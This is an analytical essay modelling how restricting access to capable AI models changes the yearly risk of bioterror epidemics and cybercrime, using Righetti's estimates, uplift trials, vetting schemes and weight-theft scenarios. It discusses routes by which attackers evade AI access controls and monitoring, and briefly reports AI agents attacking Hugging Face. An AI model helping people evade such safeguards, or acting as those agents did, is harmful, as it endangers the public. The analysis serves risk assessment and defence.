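A developer can learn something about the rate of attempted attacks from its own users. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes a hypothetical separate service for biology questions, with identity checks, automated monitoring and human review of the most suspicious requests. Monitoring that works against a few attackers can fail against many, so the paper suggests that the developer should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build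 bioweapons with the developer's models. In the paper's example, the monitoring catches 99.4% of attackers before they have had enough help. If 200 people tried, one or two would probably still get through.

Such monitoring would reveal a high attack rate quickly but would take very long to reveal a low one. If a million people used the service for a year and perfect monitoring found no attackers, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 3 per million, the top of Righetti's interval for biology PhDs. Ruling out his rate of 0.03 per million for STEM graduates would take 100 million person-years without an attempt (own calculation). Monitoring would also miss attackers who avoided the service because they expected to be monitored.

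### Waves

An average over 30 years may not fit any particular year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals without ties to any group carried out half of them. An estimate based on the earlier years would have been less than a third of the later rate. Righetti thinks news of a dangerous new virus, or a first attack, might produce a similar wave of imitators. He cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them.

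The evidence on epidemics is less alarming so far. COVID-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, and one of Righetti's reviewers even expected the pandemic to put people off them. Another thought that cuts to American science funding might make scientists more likely to radicalise. Neither suggestion is supported by data, so an estimator who wants to allow for waves can do little more than widen the interval.

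### How many give up

The biases so far mostly make the recorded rate too low. However, Righetti's rate includes everyone who works on a weapon for a month, and many of them would later give up, so the danger is smaller than the rate alone suggests. He estimates that of 100 such people, 32 would still be trying after three months, 16 after six months, 8 after a year (with an interval of 2 to 30) and 4 after two years.

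He bases this curve on terrorist case histories, most of them bomb plots, and on the survey by Williams and colleagues. In the case histories, between 5% and 45% of plotters lasted a year. The survey respondents thought about 5% would. As a check, he compares these numbers with how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. These activities are different, but they show that most people who begin something difficult soon stop. Attackers can also turn to easier weapons. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents and then switched to the nerve gas sarin.

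Anyone who uses this attack rate must therefore count people who give up as failures when estimating s, the success probability. Otherwise, the calculation treats someone who loses interest after five weeks as if they had worked for two years. Righetti allows for people giving up in his estimate of how many could make a virus. Based on the survey's median answers, 85% of the successes among STEM graduates would come from those who kept going for at least six months, and 63% from those who kept going for at least a year.

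An AI system could change this by making the work faster. If it cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would persist long enough to finish, even with no more resolve than before (own calculation from his curve). Restricting access would then prevent attacks partly because some people would give up before finishing the slower work.

### Are skilled people more likely to attack?

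Multiplying an average attack rate by an average success probability assumes that intent and skill are independent. The true risk is higher if the people who could succeed are also the most likely to try, and lower if they are the least likely. Righetti assumes that someone with a biology PhD is ten times as likely to make an attempt as a STEM graduate and 30 times as likely as someone with neither qualification.

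One argument for this is that biologists are more aware that such a weapon is possible. Another is that people are more willing to attempt something when they expect to succeed. Someone who believes a weapon would take three months and have a 20% chance of working is more likely to start than someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance.

The strongest case is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If he sent them, his profession had taught him how to do something almost nobody else could have done. One such attacker among 150,000 biology PhDs over 30 years is a rate of 0.2 per million per year, close to Righetti's 0.3. But a single case is compatible with rates from 0.006 to 1.2 per million per year (own calculation).

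The case is also poor evidence that experts want to kill as many people as possible. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the letters could not have started an epidemic, and the suspected motive was to win political support for Ivins's vaccine research. The case does support a higher estimate of the rate of biological attacks by experts.

Skilled attackers are probably also overrepresented in the historical record. Of the four people whose crimes Righetti considers closest to epidemic terrorism, three had a scientific or academic background: Ivins; Ted Kaczynski, a former professor who sent mail bombs to bring down industrial society; and Seiichi Endo, a trained biologist who tried to produce botulinum and anthrax for Aum Shinrikyo. But incompetent attackers are less likely to get far enough for others to notice, and some may give up without leaving a trace.

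Capable people may be less dangerous than average, for several reasons. Four of Righetti's eleven reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, though two argued the opposite. One of the four reasoned that such people tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism. Most terrorists also want attention for a cause, which they can get with much less work by using a bomb. A contagious disease would also kill the terrorists' own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. This last argument is weaker for someone acting alone, who may have no supporters to protect.

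An estimator who wrongly assumes that intent and skill are independent can understate the risk badly but cannot overstate it by much, at least when experts are rare. Suppose that a million people make one attempt a year between them. A thousand of them are experts with a 20% chance of success, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. If intent and skill are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0012 a year. If experts are 30 times as likely as the others to make an attempt, it is 0.0068, nearly six times as many. If experts are a tenth as likely, it is 0.0010, only 15% fewer than under independence (own calculation with invented numbers). That reduction is small because the many novices still succeed occasionally.

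A powerful AI system would make novices more likely to succeed, and perhaps more willing to try. In Righetti's scenario with advanced AI help, the attack rate doubles to 0.06 per million for STEM graduates and to 0.02 per million for people without a degree, while the rate for biology PhDs stays at 0.3 per million. The doubling is a guess, and three of his reviewers thought that raising the rate at all was too speculative. If he is right, part of the added risk, U, comes from people who would never have started without the system, so restricting it prevents some attempts as well as making others fail.

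### Attackers who already exist

Cybercrime is far more common. Redwood Research says that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay. It gives no source and was writing when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale. Even 10,000 hackers would be fewer than two per million of the world's adults, but that rate is still more than 50 times Righetti's rate for STEM graduates (own calculation). The difference in the number of attacks is larger still, because a paid hacker may carry out dozens a year.

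These people already have the skill, so Redwood Research argues that AI must add to the harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. If breaking into a small firm costs $10,000 in a hacker's time and yields $5,000, nobody would do it for the money. If an AI system lowers the cost to $1,000, existing criminals have a reason to attack far more small firms. People who could never have hacked unaided may also join in, as Righetti expects graduates and amateurs to attempt what once required a PhD.

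The argument assumes that AI is not "massively superhuman" at hacking. That was a safe assumption for GPT-4, but it is less safe for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted in 2026 because of the models' ability to find software flaws. A system that finds flaws no hired hacker would have found makes new attacks possible and old ones cheaper.

For ordinary cybercrime, as with the bank break-ins in the previous section, restricting access mainly changes the number of attacks. Existing hackers also carry on without the model. Suppose that 10,000 hackers each carry out 10 successful attacks a year without a certain model and 15 with it. If they all have access, there are 150,000 attacks a year, 50,000 more than without the model. If access is randomly cut a thousandfold, to 10 hackers, the total falls to 100,050. This removes 99.9% of the added attacks and a third of all attacks, but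 the probability of at least one attack is still 100% (own calculation with invented numbers).

Restrictions on cyber models can also let more harmful requests through than restrictions on biology models and still be adequate. Redwood Research suggests that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 criminal requests through, an average of $1,000 per request. It assumes that a bioterrorist might need only a few hundred requests to cause a catastrophe. A safeguard that let through 1,000 harmful requests a year might therefore be acceptable for a hacking tool but disastrous for a biology service.

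This does not hold for every cyberattack. An attack that shut down all of a country's hospitals for weeks might have only a 1% chance of happening in a year, and restricting access could then lower that chance almost in proportion to the cut in access. Many people have the skill for such an attack, but those who hack for money usually want victims who can pay. The number who would rather destroy a hospital network than hold it to ransom is as uncertain as the number who would start an epidemic.

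## What does the calculation give in a full worked case?

Righetti estimates the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He multiplies the attack rates from the previous section by estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus and how often a release would spread. He does not calculate how restricting access would change this probability, but he estimates most of the factors separately for three groups of people, so we can recalculate the risk with the AI system unavailable to some of them.

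### Six factors

An epidemic, in Righetti's definition, kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six factors:

- Actors: the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment.
- Laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with nobody trying to stop them.
- Operational success: the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials, avoid the police and release the virus.
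- Radicalization: the attack rate, r, for each group.
- Escalation: the probability that a release becomes an epidemic.
- Deaths: the average number of people such an epidemic would kill.

The number of actors corresponds to N, and the product of laboratory success, operational success and escalation corresponds to s. The first five factors together give λ. In his main results, λ is small enough to approximate the probability of an epidemic.

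| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
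| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Righetti estimates that the equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000. Most people in the world cannot afford that, so his model has about 220 million potential attackers, though one of his reviewers asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan. Denying AI access to anyone outside that group does not reduce this risk, so any reduction in the number of people with access has to be calculated from the 220 million, not from the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

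Laboratory success is harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0% to 5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. The survey by Williams and colleagues implies about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs, after allowing for people who give up. Righetti settles on 1% and 20%, with 90% credible intervals of 0.1% to 4% and 5% to 50%.

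He looks at other crimes to estimate the chance of operational success. In one database, 10 of the 48 people who tried to obtain a biological weapon (21%) got one. He adjusts figures like this upwards because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more able or more determined than most would-be terrorists. Several of his reviewers had pointed out that treating laboratory and operational success as independent would understate the risk.

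The probability of escalation is the product of three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. The average toll of 2.5 million deaths comes from the record of natural epidemics. Both numbers are the same for all three groups, with or without AI, so an error in either would change every result below by the same proportion without changing the factor by which a restriction lowers the risk.

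### From 0.15% to 1.05%

Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make and release a virus without advanced AI (90% credible interval 23,000 to 405,000), and that the yearly probability of an epidemic would be 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%).

His main scenario is a future AI system that crosses two thresholds. It crosses the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, access to AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It crosses the planning threshold if STEM graduates use it to write attack plans that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

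If AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the number of capable people rises to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because nearly all the newly capable people come from groups whose members are less likely to attack than biology PhDs.

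The planning threshold has no visible effect on the inputs. Righetti keeps operational success at 26% for STEM graduates because he assumes that AI makes planning easier, but that this is offset by the lower average ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage, compared with those who managed it unaided. The risk rises because laboratory success improves and because he assumes that the attack rate doubles in the two groups without a biology PhD. If the attack rates stayed the same, the risk would reach only 0.69%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase (own calculation from his central values).

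He puts the expected deaths at 2,000 a year without advanced AI and 14,000 with it. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 rather than 2,000. The figures differ because 2,000 is the median of his simulations, while 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics raise. Strictly, an expected toll is an average, so it should be higher than the figures he gives.

### Two traps in the published figures

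Righetti's summary tables describe the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but he uses the numbers as the share who succeed, and he calls them a success rate where he derives them. Someone who repeated the calculation taking the tables' label literally would wrongly get a risk of 0.18% at baseline and 2.7% with AI, a fifteenfold rise instead of a sevenfold one (own calculation).

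The values are also inconsistent. The tables in the results section give 67%, 26% and 26% for the three groups, while the executive summary gives 67%, 33% and 33%. The text mentions 50% for novices just before a table that gives 26%. The calculations below use 26%, which he uses to calculate the number of capable people. With 33%, the risk would be 0.17% at baseline and 1.38% with AI, and with 50% it would be 0.20% and 1.96% (own calculation).

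The abstract on the report's web page can also mislead readers. It gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches the medians of Righetti's eleven reviewers, not his own estimate in the full report. Combining the baseline from one version with the AI scenario from the other would give a rise of either four times or more than ten times.

### Taking access away

This example assumes that an AI system has crossed both thresholds and that everyone in the three groups can use it. For STEM graduates at baseline, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could make and release a virus. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they carry out 0.0016 successful releases a year. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so they contribute 0.031% to the annual risk. With AI, 572,000 of them are capable and the attack rate doubles, which raises their contribution to 0.69%. The table shows the results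 for each group (own calculation from Righetti's central values, rounded after adding).

| Step | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Releases a year, baseline | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0081 |
| Baseline risk (B) | 0.121% | 0.031% | 0.010% | 0.162% |
| Capable people, open access | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,200 |
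| Releases a year, open access | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 | 0.0568 |
| Risk with open access | 0.241% | 0.686% | 0.208% | 1.136% |
| Added risk (U), in percentage points | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.198 | 0.973 |

The totals differ slightly from his 0.15% and 1.05% because he runs 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor's value from its range, while the table multiplies only the central values.

If a developer restricts the system, the total risk is the baseline of 0.162% plus the added risk from the people who still have access. This result holds if people who lose access go back to their baseline skill and attack rate, nobody shares an account, and no other system offers the same help.

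If a random 1% of each group keeps access, 1% of each group's added risk remains. The biology PhDs then add 0.0012 percentage points, the STEM graduates 0.0066 and the others 0.0020, which brings the total to 0.172%. If all the biology PhDs keep access and nobody else does, all 0.121 points of their added risk remain, and the total is 0.283%. If only 1,500 randomly chosen biology PhDs keep access, they add 0.0012 points, and the total is 0.163%.

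| Who has access | Number of people | Headcount cut | Total risk a year | Fall in added risk | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the three groups | 220 million | None | 1.14% | None | None |
| Random 1% of each group | 2.2 million | 100 | 0.17% | 100 times | 6.6 times |
| All biology PhDs | 150,000 | 1,470 | 0.28% | 8 times | 4.0 times |
| Random 1,500 biology PhDs | 1,500 | 147,000 | 0.16% | 807 times | 6.9 times |
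| Nobody | 0 | Complete | 0.16% | Complete | 7.0 times |

### The baseline as a floor

Restricting access can reduce the total risk by at most a factor of seven, because the baseline risk remains however few people keep access. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of this baseline risk, although they make up less than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

The first cuts therefore achieve nearly all of the reduction, whereas under saturation they would hardly matter. A random tenfold cut in every group lowers the total from 1.14% to 0.26%, and a hundredfold cut lowers it to 0.17%. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold cut lowers it by less than another 0.01 percentage points, which prevents about one epidemic every 11,000 years (own calculation).

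The floor depends on which harms B includes. Righetti's baseline contains only epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. He gives his reviewers a figure of 1 in 20 for the yearly chance of a natural pandemic about as deadly as the 2009 swine flu. If B includes all such epidemics, whatever their cause, it is above 5%, and a complete restriction lowers the total only from about 6.1% to 5.2% (own calculation). The restriction prevents exactly as many epidemics as before, but the proportional reduction is much smaller.

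If AI also makes each attack worse, the risk that remains after completely withdrawing the system is a smaller share of the risk with open access. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps attackers find a virus that is more likely to spread and kills 10 million people on average. The probability of an epidemic rises to 1.3%, and expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. By his figures, completely withdrawing that system would make an epidemic about nine times less likely and cut expected deaths 26-fold (own calculation).

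### Who keeps access

In this model, giving access to 2.2 million people from all three groups adds only a twelfth as much risk as giving it to 150,000 biology PhDs, although the first population is almost 15 times as large. Giving access to one PhD adds as much risk as giving it to about 25 STEM graduates or 800 people from the third group (own calculation).

This is awkward for a developer who wants to reserve a biology model for qualified scientists. They have the best use for it, but they are also the most likely to attack, according to Righetti's estimate, and most of them could finish the practical steps after succeeding in the laboratory. Releasing the model to a random 1% of the public would be useless as a policy, because few of those people would need it and most of the researchers who do would be shut out.

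The comparison depends heavily on the attack rate of biology PhDs, which Righetti assumes, on thin evidence, is ten times that of STEM graduates. If the two rates were equal at baseline, giving all PhDs, and no one else, access would cut the added risk 72-fold instead of 8-fold. Choosing between all PhDs and a random 1% of everyone would then make little difference, because either policy would leave about 1% of the added risk (own calculation).

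At either attack rate, the added risk falls by far less than the headcount cut of 1,470, because the developer has kept access for the people who add the most risk per person.

### Added risk and total risk

A developer that randomly cut access by a factor of 100 could truthfully claim that misuse of its system had become 100 times less likely, even though an epidemic had become only 6.6 times less likely.

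The difference in percentage points avoids this ambiguity because the cut removes 0.96 points of risk whether one starts from the added risk or from the total. This prevents about one epidemic every 104 years (own calculation), which is the benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of denying people access.

### Testing the uplift

All of these benefits depend on the assumption that AI raises STEM graduates' chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Righetti was one of the senior authors. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a virologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others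 could also use large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better (own calculation, by Newcombe's method). This narrowly excludes the 10-point improvement used in Righetti's laboratory threshold.

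However, the trial's tasks were easier than the one he describes. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and let participants do the tasks separately. His threshold requires people to buy their own materials and carry out the whole process. So the 6.6% success rate without AI does not show that his 1% is too low.

AI did seem to help people get further. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group met the standard, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

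The table compares open access with a random hundredfold cut in access (own calculation). Every row except the last applies the estimate for a typical task to Righetti's laboratory success rates and leaves his attack rates at their baseline values. The last row repeats his full scenario.

| Effect of AI on laboratory success | Total risk, open access | Total risk after the cut | Percentage points removed |
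|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162% | 0.162% | 0 |
| 1.42 times, except for biology PhDs | 0.180% | 0.162% | 0.017 |
| 1.42 times for everyone | 0.230% | 0.163% | 0.067 |
| 2.62 times for everyone | 0.425% | 0.165% | 0.260 |
| Righetti's scenario | 1.136% | 0.172% | 0.964 |

If the uplift is zero and the system does not lead more people to try, restricting access prevents no epidemics, even if the developer shuts out all but one person in a million. If AI makes everyone 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the hundredfold cut still lowers the added risk a hundredfold, but it removes only a fourteenth as much risk as in Righetti's scenario, and total risk falls by less than a third.

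### How far the trial settles the matter

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rates they found were much lower, which left them only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also too short to show how much AI helps people who keep trying for a year or more. Each person had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work (own calculation). Righetti reads the expert survey as implying that most STEM graduates who succeed at making a virus do so after at least a year of effort.

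Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with AI access never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result.

A more important limit is that the models date from mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about six weeks into the trial. All are older than the models that developers restricted in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

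Other laboratory trials have been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In the other, which had ten, the group with AI tended to do better, but the trial was too small to give a reliable result.

Trials on computers have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. This gain may carry over only partly to the laboratory, where knowing the right answer is not enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.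 It also cites a finding that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through making a live virus, which suggests that the results from mid-2025 may understate the uplift.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with a newer model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The trial measured how much more Beam helps than another AI system, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how much AI adds to internet access. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection describes the study as not statistically significant. The company says its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are still at an early stage.

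## Does vetting keep out attackers as well as it keeps out everyone else?

When only the biology PhDs in Righetti's model keep access, the number of users falls 1,470-fold but the added risk falls only eightfold. A developer who vets applicants hopes for the opposite result, in which attackers lose access more often than other people do. Attacker retention, q, measures how well this works. It is the share of the added risk that remains because some attackers keep or regain access, so the total risk after a restriction is

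B + q × U

If all would-be attackers are equally dangerous, q is the share of them who still get access. If 5 out of 100 do, q is 5% and the added risk falls 20-fold, even if the number of users falls a millionfold. If some attackers are more dangerous than others, each counts in proportion to the risk they add. In the example with the PhDs, q is about 12%.

The number of users does not appear in the formula, so it matters only through its effect on q. If access is cut at random, q equals the headcount ratio, the fraction of users who keep access. That ratio is 10% after a tenfold cut and 0.1% after a thousandfold cut. A q of 5% is therefore twice as good as a random cut when access is cut tenfold, but 50 times worse when it is cut a thousandfold.

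### Attackers who apply

Most people outside a trusted access programme are outside it because they never applied, but would-be attackers have a stronger reason to apply. Suppose that 100 million people could use a model and that its developer restricts it to 100,000 of them, accepting half of 200,000 applicants. If 30 out of 100 would-be attackers apply and the developer rejects 80% of them, six get in. q is then 6%, which is 60 times the headcount ratio of 0.1%, even though the developer rejected attackers more often than honest applicants (own calculation with invented numbers). To bring q down to 0.1%, the developer would have to reject all but one in 300 of the attackers who apply.

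Attackers are probably more likely to apply if they can give a plausible reason for needing access. A criminal hacker may already work in computer security, and Anthropic's Defense tier is open to independent researchers. Someone with no laboratory who wants to start an epidemic would find it harder to explain why he needs a virology model. A state could set up a research institute just to apply.

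### Insiders and borrowed accounts

Some people have access without applying for it. An opinion piece in TechRadar points out that support staff, contractors and partner companies can all have access to a model that is officially restricted. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

Few insiders are likely to be attackers themselves. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 1,000 employees would make one attempt to start an epidemic every 3,300 years (own calculation). The greater danger is that an insider passes the model to someone else. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, assumes that about 1,000 employees at leading American developers handled model weights in their daily research in late 2024. Dean also assumes that 0.5% to 1% of the staff who know the most valuable research secrets leak them to a rival state, as spies or under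 coercion. He bases the lower figure loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If the same share applied to those who handle the weights, 5 to 10 of them would be working for another government.

Users can also share their accounts or have them stolen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor and had found no breach of its own systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

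The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks, so the incident doesn't show that an attacker got in. But if curious people could get in on the first day, some attackers probably could too, which is evidence that q was not zero. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have breached the model already, but he offered no evidence beyond the incident.

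Lindner first argues that users of a smaller programme will lose control of accounts less often, using the same calculation as for attacks. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 2% with 20 users, 86% with 2,000 and nearly 100% with 200,000 (own calculation with an invented rate).

A leaked account adds to q only if an attacker obtains it. Criminals who already trade in stolen passwords are well placed to do so, but someone working alone to start an epidemic might never come across one. The same number of leaked accounts therefore probably raises q more for cybercrime than for bioterrorism.

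### Theft of the weights

A stolen account gives access to one or a few people, and the developer can close it. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, every attacker with suitable hardware regains access. Suppose that the weights have a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, that a leak restores access to all attackers for the whole year, and that the restriction otherwise lets in 0.1% of them. The average q is then

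(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.051, or about 5%

The added risk falls about 20-fold instead of 1,000-fold. In Righetti's scenario, the total yearly risk is 0.21% instead of 0.16% (own calculation). Stricter vetting barely helps, because q would still be 5% even if the developer rejected every attacker who applied. For theft to contribute no more than 0.1% to q, the yearly chance of a leak would have to be at most 1 in 1,000.

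The risk is also uneven from year to year, which the average doesn't show. The restriction works almost perfectly in 19 years out of 20 and does nothing in the other year.

If a leak is equally likely at any time in the year, attackers who get the weights have them for half of that year on average, and q is about 2.6% in the first year. But the developer cannot recall leaked weights, so the risk accumulates. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance that the weights have leaked within five years is 23% (own calculation).

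The thief may also keep the weights private. An intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have little reason to share it with terrorists. If only one theft in five made the model widely available, the average q for lone attackers would be 1.1% (own calculation). However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen models could carry the same risks as open-weight models without any of the mitigations. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at meetings in January 2026 also feared that a broad range of actors could adapt a stolen model.

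The 5% is an illustration, and the evidence on the true figure is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If ten developers had each faced a 5% yearly chance of theft for three years, the chance of no thefts would have been about 21%, so the record is compatible with the 5% figure (own calculation with assumed numbers). The experts at the January meetings thought many developers still had security closer to that of a university or start-up and could miss a break-in.

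Later incidents have not settled the question. In October 2026, intruders reached some of Anthropic's business systems, including sales and personnel. According to *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, Anthropic said that the intruders did not reach any model weights. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm before 2027 that those agents had taken OpenAI weights. The group is small, and a theft could go unconfirmed.

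The standards that security specialists use would allow a yearly chance of theft well above 5%. A 2024 report on protecting model weights by the research institute RAND identifies 38 ways of attacking them and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Dean quantifies the levels by saying that a developer meets one if it has a 95% chance of defeating a single attempt by that kind of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. A developer who only just met this standard would have a 5% chance of losing the weights in each attempt, and a 26% chance over a year with six attempts (own calculation, assuming independent attempts).

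Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could withstand individual professional hackers at the end of 2024, but not crime syndicates or insiders. They may have improved since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and criticises the company for not setting a numerical threshold. The aim covers attacks by Anthropic's own employees, but not by states that develop new attacks for a particular target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protection against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

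### Checking who the users are

Vetting can also make q lower than the headcount ratio if it deters or rejects attackers much more often than other people. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for biology, which covers AI tools that design proteins. It proposes checking the user as well as the output, because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's design whether it is dangerous. The approach borrows from the rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

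Their scheme has three tiers:

- A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms his identity and purpose and takes responsibility for him. The host of the tool refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.
- Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to produce something that resembles an influenza protein. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria does the same, the host investigates.
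- The host looks for suspicious patterns over longer periods, and a person decides whether to suspend the user.

Hosts would also share lists of banned users, so that someone who lost access to one tool could not simply move to another.

The first tier would exclude almost all amateurs. In Righetti's model, that could remove most of the added risk, because people without a biology PhD account for 88% of it. But if institutions vouched for every biology PhD, q would still be 12% before any monitoring. The other two tiers would have to stop nine in ten attackers with biology PhDs to bring q down to 1.2% (own calculation).

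Institutions are least able to reject these attackers. The employer of Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, would probably have vouched for him. Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse by someone with a legitimate job is hard to detect, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. They think the scheme would work best against people acting alone.

To estimate q, a developer would need to know how many attackers such checks let through. The proposal gives no error rate for checks against money laundering. A bank cannot easily measure its own error rate, because its records do not identify the launderers it missed.

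The United States has a closer parallel in its clearance for handling dangerous pathogens and toxins. The clearance is meant to keep these materials away from people who might intend to misuse them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013), and the FBI checks each applicant against a list of restrictions set by law. An earlier official page describes the check as a search of electronic records. In 2024, the program denied access to 18 people and had 8,902 active clearances. Its earlier reports list 17 denials and 8,599 active clearances for 2023, and 16 denials and 8,516 active clearances for 2022.

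That is about one refusal for every 500 clearances. The true refusal rate may be higher, because the programme counts clearances in force rather than applications. Either way, the rate could be low because few dangerous people apply or because the check misses most of them, so it does not measure the check's error rate. A search of records will not catch an attacker who has no record.

The absence of attacks by cleared people would not settle this either. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, a group of 8,902 people would attempt to start an epidemic about once every 370 years (own calculation). Even if vetting let every attacker through, a century could therefore pass without an attack by anyone it had cleared.

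Vetting may do more by discouraging attackers than by catching them. Feldman and colleagues argue that people are less likely to misuse a tool if they know the host can trace what they do. In Redwood Research's proposal, users submit a passport, and those who try to misuse the model face a permanent ban and a report to the FBI. If this deters 27 of the 30 attackers who would otherwise have applied, and vetting still admits one in five of the rest, q falls from 6% to 0.6% (own calculation). Nobody has measured an effect of this size. An attacker who expects to die may not care about punishment, though he would still want to avoid arrest before the attack. Those who are deterred can also turn to other models.

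### A hundred chances to catch an attacker

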